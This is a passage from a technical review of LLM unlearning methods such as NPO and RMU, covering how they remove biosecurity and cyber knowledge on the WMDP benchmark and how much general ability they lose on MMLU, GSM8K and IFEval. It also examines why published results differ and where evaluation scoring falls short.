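Fan and colleagues repeated the comparison on a larger model, Qwen2.5-14B, where neither method got very close to chance on biology, with NPO at 36% and RMU at 32%. NPO scored 72% on MMLU and RMU 76%. On MathQA, a multiple-choice test of mathematical word problems, they scored 51% and 53%. Both gaps are much smaller than the 14-point MMLU gap on Llama. Fan and colleagues describe NPO's multiple-choice scores on general tests as comparable to RMU's, which is fair for Qwen but odd for Llama, though their judgement also covers MathQA and TruthfulQA, a test of common misconceptions. When the models have to write out their answers, the gap between the two methods is large on both Qwen and Llama.

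### The results together

Each cell below gives accuracy in percent before and after unlearning, followed in brackets by the share of the above-chance margin that the method removed. A low share is better for MMLU, where the aim is to lose no accuracy. Łucki and colleagues give no starting value with their cyber scores, so those shares use the 44.0% that Li and colleagues report for the same model. The Llama and Qwen shares assume a starting biology score between 65% and 80%.

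| Study and model | Method | Biosecurity | Cyber | MMLU |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Li and colleagues, Zephyr-7B | LLMU | 63.7 → 59.5 (11%) | 44.0 → 39.5 (24%) | 58.1 → 44.7 (40%) |
| | SCRUB | 63.7 → 43.8 (51%) | 44.0 → 39.3 (25%) | 58.1 → 51.2 (21%) |
| | SSD | 63.7 → 50.2 (35%) | 44.0 → 35.0 (47%) | 58.1 → 40.7 (53%) |
| | RMU | 63.7 → 31.2 (84%) | 44.0 → 28.2 (83%) | 58.1 → 57.1 (3%) |
| Same study, Yi-34B | RMU | 75.3 → 30.7 (89%) | 49.7 → 29.0 (84%) | 72.6 → 70.6 (4%) |
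| Same study, Mixtral-8x7B | RMU | 74.8 → 34.0 (82%) | 52.0 → 30.8 (79%) | 68.2 → 67.1 (3%) |
| Łucki and colleagues, Zephyr-7B | NPO on biology | 64.4 → 29.5 (89%) | 44.0 → 36.9 (37%) | 58.1 → 52.1 (18%) |
| | NPO on cyber | 64.4 → 62.0 (6%) | 44.0 → 32.2 (62%) | 58.1 → 55.3 (8%) |
| | RMU | 64.4 → 29.9 (88%) | not listed | 58.1 → 57.1 (3%) |
| | DPO refusals on biology | 64.4 → 27.9 (93%) | 44.0 → 33.5 (55%) | 58.1 → 49.7 (25%) |
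| SimNPO paper by Fan and colleagues, Zephyr-7B | NPO | 65 → 26 (98%) | not tested | 59 → 44 (44%) |
| | SimNPO | 65 → 26 (98%) | not tested | 59 → 48 (32%) |
| | RMU | 65 → 32 (83%) | not tested | 59 → 57 (6%) |
| Benchmark study by Fan and colleagues, Llama-3-8B-Instruct | NPO | 28 after (over 90%) | not tested | 46 after |
| | RMU | 27 after (over 90%) | not tested | 60 after |
| Same study, Qwen2.5-14B | NPO | 36 after (73–80%) | not tested | 72 after |
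| | RMU | 32 after (83–87%) | not tested | 76 after |

### Where NPO matches RMU

NPO matches RMU on biology accuracy. In four direct comparisons, the two tie twice, NPO's accuracy is six points lower once (26% against 32% on Zephyr-7B), and RMU's is four points lower once (32% against 36% on Qwen). The six-point difference is larger than sampling error, but it's hard to say how much it matters. Since 25% is only an approximate floor, lowering accuracy from 30% to 26% may not remove any more knowledge.

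RMU scores higher on MMLU in all four comparisons, by 5, 13, 14 and 4 points. Chongyu Fan led the studies behind three of them, so the comparisons aren't quite independent, but they cover three different models.

RMU's results also vary much less between studies. On Zephyr-7B, the three studies report biology accuracy of 31.2%, 29.9% and 32% after RMU, and all three report 57% on MMLU. Some of this agreement may come from studies testing the same released weights. NPO lowers the same model's MMLU score by 6 points in one study and 15 in another.

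The MMLU losses under NPO are too large to be mainly the result of successful unlearning. A model that forgot hazardous biology should do somewhat worse on MMLU's virology questions, but the effect on the total should be small. Zephyr-7B scores 33 points above chance across 57 subjects, so erasing everything it knows in one subject of average size would lower its total by about 0.6 points. RMU's one-point loss is equivalent to losing about two subjects entirely. The six-point loss in Łucki and colleagues' NPO run is equivalent to losing ten subjects, and the fifteen-point loss in the SimNPO paper to losing about twenty-five, which is more than the number of MMLU subjects that border on bioweapons.

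All these comparisons are between single models, but each method can trade forgetting against general ability by changing the weight on the retain loss. NPO at a gentler setting might match RMU on MMLU and forget a bit less. The benchmark study by Fan and colleagues traced curves of this trade-off for RMU, SimNPO and DPO, using scores that combine multiple-choice tests and written answers. RMU had the better trade-off where the models kept a reasonable level of general ability. SimNPO could forget more, but with a larger loss of general ability. The study has no such curve for plain NPO, though SimNPO ranked best among the methods of its family.

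### Cyber

There is much less evidence on cyber. Neither of Fan and colleagues' studies tested it. Łucki and colleagues left it out of their main results because the gap between original and unlearned models is much smaller there, which makes the results more volatile.

On Zephyr-7B, a three-point drop in cyber accuracy is nominally a sixth of the model's margin above chance, but the method may have had little effect. Larger models give a clearer signal because they start with higher accuracy (52.0% for Mixtral-8x7B), but among the methods here, only RMU has cyber results on them.

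Essentially the only NPO result on cyber comes from Łucki and colleagues, who trained a second model on questions about the cyber corpora, with the same settings as for biology. It scored 32.2% on cyber and 55.3% on MMLU. NPO removed about 62% of the margin over chance, while RMU removed 83% in Li and colleagues' table, where it scored 28.2%. The four-point difference is nearly three standard errors, so RMU's lead is probably real. RMU also unlearned biology and cyber in a single model and lowered MMLU by one point in total, whereas NPO lowered it by six points for biology in one model and nearly three for cyber in another. None of these studies used NPO to unlearn both in one model.

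NPO lost less MMLU accuracy in the cyber run than in the biology run, but mostly because it lowered hazardous accuracy less. It lost 0.17 points of MMLU for each point it took off biology accuracy and 0.24 for each point off cyber. These rates are rough, and data quality may partly explain the difference. Łucki and colleagues describe the cyber corpora as mostly scraped GitHub pages "of oftentimes doubtful quality".

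The NPO model trained on biology questions also fell to 36.9% on cyber, losing 37% of the margin, though its forget set contained no cyber text. Training on cyber lowered biology accuracy only from 64.4% to 62.0%. With DPO, the model that learned to refuse biology questions scored 33.5% on cyber, about the same as the model that learned to refuse cyber questions (33.7%).

General damage can't explain the whole drop in cyber accuracy, because the biology-trained NPO model lost only 18% of its MMLU margin. I suspect these models also learned something about the question format, for instance to avoid the right letter whenever a multiple-choice question sounds technical and dangerous. A cyber score can evidently fall by seven to ten points without any training on cyber, so a study that reports a modest fall needs a control, such as a model unlearned on some other subject, to show that the fall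 comes from lost hacking knowledge.

### Who chose the settings

Many of these numbers come from papers that propose a new method, and the researchers who propose it also choose the settings for the methods they compare against. They know their own method best and have an incentive to keep tuning it. LLMU's poor results come from the paper that introduced RMU, and SimNPO's four-point lead over NPO on MMLU comes from the paper that introduced SimNPO. I'd put little weight on that lead, since a better search over learning rates for SimNPO than for NPO could well produce it.

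The comparison between NPO and RMU is more likely to be reliable, because the researchers report results against their own method. Fan and colleagues developed SimNPO, and several of them also worked on other NPO variants, yet RMU keeps more general ability in both of their studies. In the benchmark study, they rank RMU as having the best overall balance.

Łucki and colleagues wanted to break both methods, not promote either, but their comparison was slightly unfair to NPO. RMU's developers had tuned their model, whereas Łucki and colleagues tuned NPO with only a limited search. They attribute the MMLU loss to their current implementation and suggest that future work combine gradient ascent with methods that edit internal representations.

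Researchers who study evaluation methods have less reason to favor a particular unlearning method, because they aren't proposing one. Ataee and Triantafillou ran twelve methods, including gradient ascent, gradient difference, NPO, SimNPO and RMU, on four models from Llama-3.2-3B up to Qwen3-32B. They measured how much unlearning changed each model's sensitivity to its own weights on hazardous, neighbouring and general texts. On Llama-3.1-8B, they classed the runs of three methods (ATU, RSV and Obliviate) as "no-op" because the sensitivity changed by less than 1.5% on every kind of text. The papers that introduced these three presented them as working unlearning methods. Either the methods don't carry over to this model or the settings didn't suit them, and the result alone doesn't show which.

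In their runs, RMU raised the model's perplexity (a measure of how badly it predicts a text) on hazardous documents by a factor of around ten thousand but left its perplexity on WikiText unchanged. The WikiText result fits the small MMLU losses in the table, although WikiText is a lenient test because it is RMU's usual retain set.

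## Why do published results for the same method differ so much?

NPO lowered Zephyr-7B's MMLU score by six points in one study and fifteen in another. Results on TOFU, a benchmark about invented authors, are even further apart. Fan and colleagues, in the SimNPO paper, and Wang and colleagues, in *Rethinking LLM Unlearning Objectives*, both used NPO to remove 5% of the authors from a 7-billion-parameter Llama-2 model. On TOFU's forgetting score, where 1 is ideal, Fan and colleagues report 0.79, while Wang and colleagues report a value below 0.0001, a clear failure.

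Fan and colleagues used the same forget loss as Wang and colleagues, but they protected general ability with ordinary training on the retain set, while Wang and colleagues used a KL penalty. The two groups also chose different values of β. Choices like these, which often appear only in an appendix, probably explain most of the variation in published results.

### The retain term

Plain NPO collapsed in Łucki and colleagues' pilot runs, but its forgetting levelled off in Zhang and colleagues' runs on TOFU. NPO's shrinking gradient weight may therefore slow unlearning enough to prevent collapse when the target is a few invented authors, but not when it is a broad subject. This is roughly how Łucki and colleagues interpret the failure.

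The NPO results on WMDP in the previous section are therefore results for NPO plus a retain term, and the weight on that term varies a lot. Łucki and colleagues settled on 0.5, the SimNPO paper fixed it at 5, and the later benchmark study by Fan and colleagues searched values between 1 and 5. These weights aren't directly comparable either, because code that sums log-probabilities over a 500-token passage starts with a forget gradient 500 times as large as code that averages them. A retain weight of 5 could limit forgetting strongly in one program and weakly in another.

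The kind of retain term matters too. Wang and colleagues tried three. Ordinary training and the KL penalty both helped NPO on TOFU, but RMU's retain term was too erratic to be useful.

### Raw papers or generated questions

Łucki and colleagues used GPT-4o mini to write their multiple-choice training questions. For biology, they gave it the papers' abstracts because these are more condensed than the full text. They skipped documents of 1,000 characters or less and cut the rest at 15,000. They asked for ten questions per document, each with one correct option and three plausible wrong ones, about concepts that a reader could answer without seeing the article. About 10,000 questions per corpus implies roughly 1,000 source documents.

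In each multiple-choice training example, the question and its options are the prompt, and NPO lowers the probability of only the correct letter and the text of that option. When NPO is applied to a raw paper, it lowers the probability of every token.

The effect of β also depends on the length of the suppressed text. If the code sums log-probabilities over tokens, NPO's weight at β = 0.05 falls to one half when a ten-token answer has lost 2.2 nats of log-probability per token, or when a 500-token passage has lost only 0.044. At the same β, NPO therefore behaves like gradient ascent for much longer on generated questions than on papers, which may have contributed to the collapse in the pilot runs.

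The benchmark study trained NPO on plain biology text, but trained DPO and the other refusal methods on question-and-answer pairs that GPT-4o generated from that text. Its comparisons between NPO and DPO therefore reflect differences in data as well as in loss.

### β, learning rate and number of steps

Wang and colleagues looked at these settings with a measure that they call the G-effect. At training step *t* it is

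$$e^{(t)}=\nabla_\theta \mathcal{R}(D;\theta^{(t)})^{\top}\,\nabla_\theta \mathcal{L}_{u}(D_u;\theta^{(t)})$$

where $\mathcal{R}$ is the model's prediction error on some set of texts *D*, and $\mathcal{L}_u$ is the unlearning loss on the forget set $D_u$. Training moves the weights against the gradient of $\mathcal{L}_u$, so a negative value means that the step makes the model worse at *D*. A good method has strongly negative values on the forget set and values of zero or more on everything else. The measure is a first-order approximation, and Wang and colleagues applied it only to TOFU.

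For gradient ascent, the result depends heavily on when training stops. In runs that removed 5% of the fictional authors in the TOFU benchmark, which took about 60 steps, the damage to the forget set could exceed the damage to other data during the first 20 steps. Between steps 20 and 40, both grew enormously, and the damage to other data matched or exceeded the damage to the forget set. This probably explains why gradient ascent with a KL penalty lowered Llama-2-7B's general usefulness score from 0.63 to 0.54 after removing 1% of the fictional authors, but to 0.00 after removing 5%. One percent of TOFU is 40 question-and-answer pairs, so five passes in batches of 16 take about 15 steps, and the 1% run ended before the damage grew sharply.

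With NPO, a larger β reduced both the forgetting and the harm to other data, and made both settle sooner. At β = 1 or 2, both effects had nearly settled by step 15, and the forgetting outweighed the harm. The overall effect on other data was negative for every loss tested, so the paper still recommends a retain term.

They also found that NPO's weight has some effect beyond slowing training down. The weight tends to be larger on examples whose removal does little harm to other data, which helps preserve general ability, but those examples also contribute less to forgetting. The weighting is sometimes wrong, more often early in training. At β = 1, some of the examples whose removal did the most harm still had weights between 0.4 and 0.6.

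After tuning, Wang and colleagues used β = 0.5 on TOFU. The benchmark study searched between 0.01 and 0.1 on biology papers, which looks like a much weaker brake until one allows for length. The product of β and the text's length in tokens determines how soon the weight fades. It is 25 for a 50-token answer at β = 0.5, and between 5 and 50 for a 500-token passage over the benchmark study's range. For Łucki and colleagues' short answers, it is only about 0.5. (All of this again assumes that the code sums over tokens.)

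The learning rate and the length of training differ just as widely. The benchmark study tried learning rates of up to 5×10⁻⁵ and stopped after 125 steps. Łucki and colleagues raised the learning rate to 1×10⁻⁵ over the first 150 steps. The early steps matter because the weights NPO uses to slow unlearning have not yet fallen much. In the SimNPO paper, Fan and colleagues found that most of these weights were close to 1 during the first pass through TOFU, and NPO reduced the model's general usefulness more than SimNPO did in those early passes.

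### Thirty papers instead of six hundred

The size of the forget set matters less than one might expect. In *LLM Unlearning Reveals a Stronger-Than-Expected Coreset Effect in Current Benchmarks*, Pal, Wang and colleagues (2025) tested whether a small part of the forget set, a "coreset", works as well as the whole. The usual forget set is already small. Li and colleagues' RMU runs used only the first 600 documents of each WMDP corpus, and Pal and colleagues treated those as the full set.

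Researchers applied NPO and RMU to Zephyr-7B, using all 600 documents and random subsets of 10%, 5% and 1%. They drew each subset five times and made more passes over the smaller sets to compensate for their size. NPO went through 600 documents 0.93 times, 60 documents 9.33 times and 30 documents 18.67 times, which is about 140 steps of four texts in each case. The experiment therefore varied the number of different documents and held the number of updates fixed. When the researchers also tried RMU with fewer passes, the small subsets did not match the full set.

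Each cell gives hazardous accuracy and then MMLU, both in percent. (Pal and colleagues report 100 minus the hazardous accuracy.)

| Forget set | NPO, biology | RMU, biology | NPO, cyber | RMU, cyber |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (original model) | 64.7 / 58.5 | 64.7 / 58.5 | 44.5 / 58.5 | 44.5 / 58.5 |
| All 600 documents | 25.9 / 52.2 | 30.5 / 57.5 | 31.8 / 56.8 | 26.4 / 57.9 |
| 60 random documents | 25.5 / 50.7 | 27.6 / 56.7 | 31.8 / 56.9 | 26.0 / 58.0 |
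| 30 random documents | 27.5 / 54.1 | 28.0 / 56.7 | 32.8 / 57.2 | 26.7 / 57.9 |

Both methods did nearly as well with 30 documents as with 600, on both subjects. RMU stayed effective with only six documents, while NPO needed about 30. The NPO result on cyber is also close to that of Łucki and colleagues (31.8% and 32.2%), although one group trained on raw text and the other on generated questions. NPO removed about 65% of the model's above-chance accuracy on cyber questions here, compared with 93% for RMU.

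To explain the effect, Pal and colleagues had OpenAI's o1 model pick out the words in each subset most relevant to biosecurity, then ran RMU for 300 passes on only those words, in their original order. This produced most of the drop in biology accuracy. They conclude that a small number of high-impact words drives unlearning, and suspect that most documents in the forget set are redundant because they are so alike.

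The keyword test covered only RMU, and the keyword explanation is quite believable for that method. Łucki and colleagues also found RMU very sensitive to keywords, because a hazardous term distorts the activations on every later token. NPO has no such trigger in its loss, so its coreset effect needs a separate explanation. Thirty papers can hardly contain the facts behind 1,273 questions, so both methods must be suppressing something broader than the contents of the documents, perhaps the model's handling of any text that resembles them.

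Pal and colleagues also averaged, in varying proportions, the weights of a model unlearned on a subset of the 600 documents and a model unlearned on all of them. Accuracy stayed about the same at every proportion, which suggests that the two models had reached similar solutions. But some of the subset models recovered their knowledge faster under later fine-tuning.

Many published NPO figures come from one run, and the repeated draws also show that a single run can mislead. With thirty random documents, the standard deviation of cyber accuracy was 4.2 points for NPO, more than a fifth of the model's margin over chance, and 0.8 for RMU. NPO's MMLU score varied by 2.9 points across draws of sixty biology papers.

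### Layers and base models

The SimNPO paper attributes RMU's smaller loss of general ability to the fact that RMU edits only three layers. Łucki and colleagues looked for the smallest set of weights responsible for the loss of hazardous knowledge in each model and found 2.0% of all weights for NPO and 0.9% for RMU. That fits the idea that NPO spreads its changes more widely, though it doesn't show that the spread causes the damage. On TOFU, Wang and colleagues found RMU's harm to other data about as large as its forgetting, so editing at one depth doesn't guarantee that the damage will be small.

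The base model also affects the results. The MMLU gap between NPO and RMU was much wider on Llama-3-8B-Instruct than on Qwen2.5-14B, though Fan and colleagues describe the Qwen run as a targeted check rather than evidence about every method. On TOFU, removing 5% of the authors with NPO lowered the usefulness score by 27% for Phi-1.5, a smaller model, and by 17% for Llama-2-7B. The learning rates also differed (2×10⁻⁵ and 1×10⁻⁵), so the model may not be the only cause.

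### What a fair comparison would hold fixed

Hazardous knowledge and general ability usually fall together during training, so the rule for choosing the final model can decide which method looks better. Łucki and colleagues say only that they searched for the best model. The benchmark study lists its search ranges but gives no rule for choosing among the runs. Two groups could train identical models and report quite different numbers because one preferred a lower biology score and the other a higher MMLU score.

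One remedy is to let every method lose the same amount of general ability, say one point of MMLU, and then compare their hazardous accuracy. Wang and colleagues tuned their settings in a similar way, using a procedure called unlearning with control. It blends the unlearned model's weights with the original's until general performance is within a set distance of where it started, and then compares forgetting. They allowed a loss of 10% for Phi-1.5 and 5% for Llama-2-7B. However, they seem to have used the control only for tuning, because the NPO models in their results lost far more than that. They also tested only on TOFU.

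The other remedy is to fix hazardous accuracy and compare how much general ability each run loses. The fixed level should be somewhat above chance (25%), perhaps 35%. Once a model is at chance, further training can keep reducing general ability without changing the hazardous score, so a run that overshoots gets the same WMDP score as one that stopped in time. This may have happened to NPO in the SimNPO paper, where it reached 26% on biology with MMLU at 44%. Pal and colleagues' NPO reached the same biology score on the same base model with MMLU at 52%.

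Researchers can avoid having to pick a level by tracing the whole trade-off. The benchmark study did this for RMU, SimNPO and DPO, but not for plain NPO.

The best available evidence on NPO comes from a few comparisons that happen to be matched. Łucki and colleagues' pair of models tie on biology and differ by five points on MMLU. Pal and colleagues' models trained on thirty random papers also tie on biology, and differ by 2.6 points on MMLU. When they chose the thirty papers that produced the largest gradients, NPO scored 24.8% on biology and 56.6% on MMLU, and RMU scored 27.4% and 56.8%. NPO's MMLU loss was therefore within a quarter of a point of RMU's, though these figures average only two runs.

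## What does an unlearned model write when it has no options to choose from?

Two unlearned models can score almost the same on WMDP and MMLU and still write very different answers. A biology score near 25% can mean that the model has lost the knowledge, that it still has it but ranks the answer letters differently, or that unlearning has damaged its writing so badly that no letter is a likely answer any more. In their benchmark study, Fan and colleagues put one WMDP question to Llama-3-8B-Instruct before and after unlearning. The original model picked the right letter, and the NPO and RMU versions picked the same wrong one. When the unlearned models had to write the answer, the NPO version repeated a meaningless string of characters, and the RMU version produced a short phrase of ordinary English words unrelated to the question.

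In *Leak@k*, Reisizadeh, Ruan and colleagues (2025) report a case in which an RMU model chose a wrong option but still gave details in its written response that they judged to be a leak.

Some models reach 25% accuracy without using the question. Liao, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Explainable LLM Unlearning Through Reasoning*, took WMDP questions whose right answer was A and moved that answer to D. Accuracy fell from 24% to zero for both a GradDiff model and a gradient ascent model. Both models evidently chose A almost every time, so they had scored 24% only because about a quarter of the right answers were A. By the usual rule, the score of zero would count as even better unlearning.

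### Scoring written answers

Fan and colleagues scored written answers on WMDP by entailment. Before each question, they showed the model two examples of the short answer format so that formatting mistakes would not count as forgetting. A separate model trained to compare texts then labelled each written answer as entailment, contradiction or neutral relative to the correct answer. One text entails another if a reader of the first would conclude that the second is true. The score is the share of questions labelled entailment, so a low score on hazardous questions means that the model's answers revealed little hazardous knowledge.

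Repeating the scoring with a larger entailment model gave nearly the same numbers. The scoring was also repeated with GPT-4o mini as the judge. For both entailment models, the 95% confidence intervals, computed by resampling the questions 1,000 times, extend at most 0.03 on either side of each score.

| Version of Llama-3-8B-Instruct | Entailment score | Score with GPT-4o mini as judge |
|---|---|---|
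| Original | 0.70 | 0.62 |
| GradDiff | 0.03 | 0.01 |
| NPO | 0.02 | 0.01 |
| SimNPO | 0.00 | 0.00 |
| RMU | 0.16 | 0.12 |
| TAR, a tamper-resistant variant of RMU | 0.00 | 0.00 |
| DPO refusals | 0.24 | 0.25 |

On this measure NPO looks far more thorough than RMU, although the two tie on multiple choice. But the gradient-based methods' scores are suspiciously low. In the printed example, the original model's written answer starts with the letter of the right option, which suggests that the options stayed in the prompt. If they did, a model that copied out an option at random would score about 0.25. NPO's score of 0.02 would then mean that the model hardly ever wrote out any option. RMU's 0.16 is also below 0.25, so answers that make no sense probably explain part of its low score too.

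TAR fits the same pattern. It is the only method in its family that scored zero, and Fan and colleagues found that it did markedly worse than RMU on written tests of general ability.

### Arithmetic and instructions

Fan and colleagues added two tests of general ability that have no answer options, to see whether the models could still write about other things. GSM8K consists of arithmetic word problems, and IFEval checks whether a model follows explicit instructions about its answer. On Llama, NPO did substantially worse than RMU on these tests, and the gap was much wider than on the multiple-choice tests.

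The clearest results are for the larger Qwen2.5-14B, where NPO scored only four points below RMU on MMLU but solved almost none of the GSM8K problems, while RMU solved 90%. On IFEval, NPO scored 14% and RMU 45%. A developer who checked only MMLU would have thought the two models roughly equal.

The Qwen result also shows that damage to writing doesn't guarantee forgetting. NPO's entailment score on the hazardous questions was 0.28, close to RMU's 0.34 and far above NPO's 0.02 on Llama. So the Qwen model could still write a correct short answer to more than a quarter of the hazardous questions, even though it could not do school arithmetic. A GSM8K solution usually takes several sentences of working, so a model that can still write a short phrase might fail there.

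NPO does not always destroy arithmetic. After Liao and colleagues used it to remove 5% of the invented authors in TOFU, the model still solved 44% of GSM8K problems, compared with 47% after RMU, 4% after GradDiff and 0.2% after plain gradient ascent. Removing a broad subject seems much more destructive than removing a few invented people, as the MMLU results also suggested.

The choice of retain set may contribute. Fan and colleagues used WikiText to preserve general ability, but encyclopedia articles contain little step-by-step arithmetic and few instructions to follow. The retain loss could therefore keep the model good at predicting Wikipedia text while its chat skills decayed. However, models unlearned with RMU kept those skills with the same retain set, so WikiText can't be the whole explanation.

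MMLU can also understate how well a method preserves general ability. DPO, which trains the model to refuse hazardous questions, was not clearly better than the gradient-based methods on MMLU, but its GSM8K and IFEval scores stayed comparable to the original model's. However, DPO left more hazardous knowledge in the written answers than NPO or RMU did.

### The scores behind the letters

Fan and colleagues' comparison of logits, the raw scores that determine the probabilities, helps explain the gap. RMU mainly changed how the four answer letters ranked against each other, while NPO pushed the scores of all four far below those of the tokens that begin malformed text.

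WMDP scoring misses this because it compares only the logits of the four answer letters. Suppose the right letter has a logit of 10, the other three have 10.1, and some junk token has 25. The scoring software records a wrong answer and leaves out the junk token, which the model would almost certainly write if it generated the next token itself. When the four letters have nearly equal logits, small leftover biases determine which one scores highest and accuracy drifts towards chance, whether or not the model still knows the subject.

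NPO's loss doesn't specify a replacement for the text it suppresses. An NPO model's MMLU score can hold up better than its writing because MMLU, like WMDP, only requires the model to rank the correct letter above the other three, even if all four have become unlikely. Adding up the probabilities the model gives to A, B, C and D would reveal this problem on both benchmarks with little extra computation.

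### Rankings and trade-off curves

Fan and colleagues ranked twelve methods on WMDP accuracy, entailment score, multiple-choice tests of general ability and written tests of general ability, then averaged the four ranks. RMU ranked first overall, and DPO ranked highest among the methods that train refusals.

Averaging ranks penalizes broken models too little. A model that answers everything with gibberish could rank first on both measures of forgetting and last on both measures of general ability, for an average rank of 6.5 out of 12, in the middle of the table. Ranks also ignore the size of a gap, so the difference between entailment scores of 0.02 and 0.00 can count for as much as the difference between 0.38 and 0.24. RMU's lead is more convincing because it appears despite these weaknesses.

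Fan and colleagues made trade-off curves by varying the weight on the retain loss for RMU and SimNPO, and β for DPO. RMU beat SimNPO on these curves as long as general ability stayed reasonable. The curves have a weakness too, because each point combines a multiple-choice result with a written one through the harmonic mean, $2ab/(a+b)$, which is close to zero whenever either result is.

The harmonic mean exaggerates SimNPO's advantage in forgetting. In the full-precision Llama results, NPO scores 28% on WMDP and 0.02 for entailment, and the entailment score pulls its combined score down to 0.04. RMU scores 27% and 0.16, for a combined score of 0.20. The multiple-choice results are practically identical, so the whole difference comes from the written answers, where gibberish counts as perfect forgetting.

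### A fifth option

Reisizadeh and colleagues added a fifth option, "Sorry, I don't know the answer", to the WMDP biology questions. The original Zephyr-7B chose it 12.4% of the time, the version unlearned with RMU 62.5%, and the version unlearned with NPO 94.2%. They took the NPO result as confirmation of over-forgetting, since that model rarely chose any of the four real answers.

But a model that had lost only that knowledge should also choose "I don't know", so the result fits successful removal about as well as it fits damage.

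The scoring method also makes the result harder to interpret. This test compared the probabilities of the options' full texts instead of their letters, so that the meaning of the fifth option would count. The other four options are mostly technical biology, and the fifth is a plain English apology. Because NPO trains a model to assign low probability to technical biology, the model might favor any ordinary sentence over those four. Adding a harmless, irrelevant control option, such as a remark about the weather, would help to settle this. Running the same test on ordinary MMLU questions would also help, because a model that had lost only hazardous biology would still answer questions on subjects such as history.

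### Many answers to the same question

Chat models normally choose each token at random according to its probability, so a fact that is missing from the likeliest answer may turn up in the twentieth. Reisizadeh and colleagues measure this with leak@k, the expected score of the most revealing answer among *k*:

$$\text{leak@}k=\mathbb{E}\Big[\max_{1\le j\le k} S_j\Big]$$

where $S_j$ is the score of answer *j*, with higher scores for answers closer to the truth. They generated 200 answers to each question and estimated leak@k for *k* up to 128. Rare leaks add up quickly. If 2 of the 200 answers leak, a user who draws one of them at random sees a leak 1% of the time, but a user who draws 128 sees one 87% of the time.

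On the WMDP biology questions, NPO's accuracy stayed at 26% for every *k* and every sampling setting. RMU leaked more as *k* grew, especially when the settings allowed unlikely tokens. The models also answered with no options in the prompt, and OpenAI's o3-mini graded the answers from 1 (uninformative) to 3 (supports the correct answer). RMU again leaked clearly when the settings allowed unlikely tokens and hardly at all when they restricted sampling to likely ones. NPO's leakage was zero throughout.

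In the multiple-choice half of this experiment, a model that guesses blindly among four options has a 25% chance of being right on a single try, but a $1-0.75^k$ chance of being right at least once in *k* tries, which is 68% for four tries and 99% for sixteen. Guessing alone would therefore make RMU's curve rise. NPO's curve stayed flat at 26%, which means its model kept giving the same useless response instead of guessing. The free answers are better evidence that RMU leaks, because a random guess seldom produces a correct explanation.

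Reisizadeh and colleagues interpret NPO's result in two ways. In their main results, they attribute the flat accuracy to overly aggressive forgetting and describe the free answers as gibberish. In the appendix, they call NPO "a robust unlearning method on WMDP" that effectively removes the target knowledge, though they acknowledge that the gibberish points to some over-unlearning. The appendix includes two sample answers. One has runs of slashes and asterisks where technical terms might go, which they interpret as masked sensitive information. The other breaks down into symbols and then turns into a request for a kitchen appliance review.

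The masking interpretation is doubtful. Liao and colleagues applied GradDiff to the same base model, and it wrote the same slashes and asterisks when asked for a country's founding date. The symbols look more like the default output of a damaged Zephyr-7B than a sign that it recognises dangerous terms.

### Scores from a judge

Liao and colleagues had a DeepSeek reasoning model grade written answers from 0 to 10, with higher always better. Three of the scores are for answers to the hazardous questions. Relevance rewards avoiding the topic, rejection rewards a clear refusal, and helpfulness rewards suggesting a safe alternative. The other three, for answers to MMLU questions, are readability, specificity and logic. These are the biology results on Zephyr-7B:

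| Version of Zephyr-7B | Relevance | Rejection | Helpfulness | Readability | Specificity | Logic |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 0.86 | 0.04 | 0.19 | 5.53 | 3.45 | 3.64 |
| Gradient ascent | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.00 |
| GradDiff | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.00 |
| NPO | 0.17 | 0.00 | 0.00 | 1.71 | 0.88 | 0.69 |
| RMU | 2.89 | 2.89 | 0.01 | 7.15 | 6.42 | 5.86 |

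Gradient ascent and GradDiff also scored zero on everything after unlearning cyber knowledge, while NPO scored 0.01 for readability and zero for specificity and logic. Gradient ascent scored zero on all six measures when it removed 10% of TOFU's authors, but it scored above zero on some measures in the smaller TOFU tasks and on MUSE, a benchmark built from news articles and books.

The three scores for general ability are the useful ones, since they show models that can't write a readable answer to an ordinary question. The hazardous-question scores are much harder to interpret. The original model scores near zero there because it answers the questions, and gradient ascent scores zero although it gives away nothing. By the written definition, gibberish ought to earn a high relevance score for avoiding the topic, so the judge was apparently grading the quality of the refusal. Such a scale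 favours the method that Liao and colleagues propose, which trains the model to reason about a question and then refuse politely. (They did check a second judge, on TOFU, and the averages moved by less than half a point.)

RMU's scores for general ability are also higher than the original model's. Unlearning is unlikely to have made Zephyr-7B write better, so differences of a point or two on this scale don't mean much.

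These were also unusually bad NPO runs. The biology model got only 23% on MMLU, which is about chance, whereas other groups' NPO versions of Zephyr-7B kept between 44% and 57%. Liao and colleagues used the default NPO settings from a public code library, and those evidently didn't suit this task. The zeros show what a collapsed model's results look like, but they are weak evidence of how NPO performs at its best.

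### Effective removal or over-forgetting?

NPO's result is arguably effective removal, because a model that answers every question about pathogens with symbols helps no one, including an attacker who tries 128 times. A model unlearned with RMU sometimes reveals the answer. A company that cared only about that risk might accept NPO's tradeoff.

A broken model would also pass all of those tests, because each of them counts nonsense as forgetting. Written tests on unrelated subjects can distinguish over-forgetting from the removal of only hazardous knowledge. Scores on the hazardous questions alone can't, whether they come from answer letters, an entailment model or a judge. If NPO had removed only hazardous biology, its GSM8K and IFEval scores should have stayed near the original model's, as DPO's did, but they didn't on either Llama or Qwen. Over-forgetting therefore better describes the NPO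 models that Fan and colleagues tested.

Researchers could also make the entailment score more informative by reporting how many of the answers were coherent. A model that writes coherent but wrong answers to most hazardous questions has probably lost the knowledge or learned to hide it. If a model writes no coherent answers, its output is not evidence of either.

It is still unclear whether the NPO models with the smallest MMLU losses can still write. Łucki and colleagues included good chat replies in their retain loss, which may protect writing better than WikiText does, and Pal and colleagues' best NPO models nearly matched RMU on MMLU. But both groups compared models using multiple-choice scores, which don't establish that the models could still write, because on Qwen a four-point gap on MMLU accompanied a total loss of arithmetic.

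## How much legitimate biology and computer security is lost as well?

An MMLU average can fall only slightly even when performance on one or two subjects is severely damaged. RMU's one-point drop on Zephyr-7B, for example, is large enough to account for the complete loss of virology and computer security.

When Li and colleagues broke RMU's MMLU results down by subject, they found that the model had kept its accuracy on college biology and college computer science but dropped sharply on virology and computer security. They had planned to keep general security knowledge, such as what ransomware is, and to remove only the more specialised material that WMDP tests. They describe the lost virology and security knowledge as introductory, so RMU evidently removed some of what they wanted to keep.

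The NPO scores in the earlier sections are all MMLU averages, which leave open whether NPO damages the neighbouring subjects too.

### How TRIAGE looks for nearby damage

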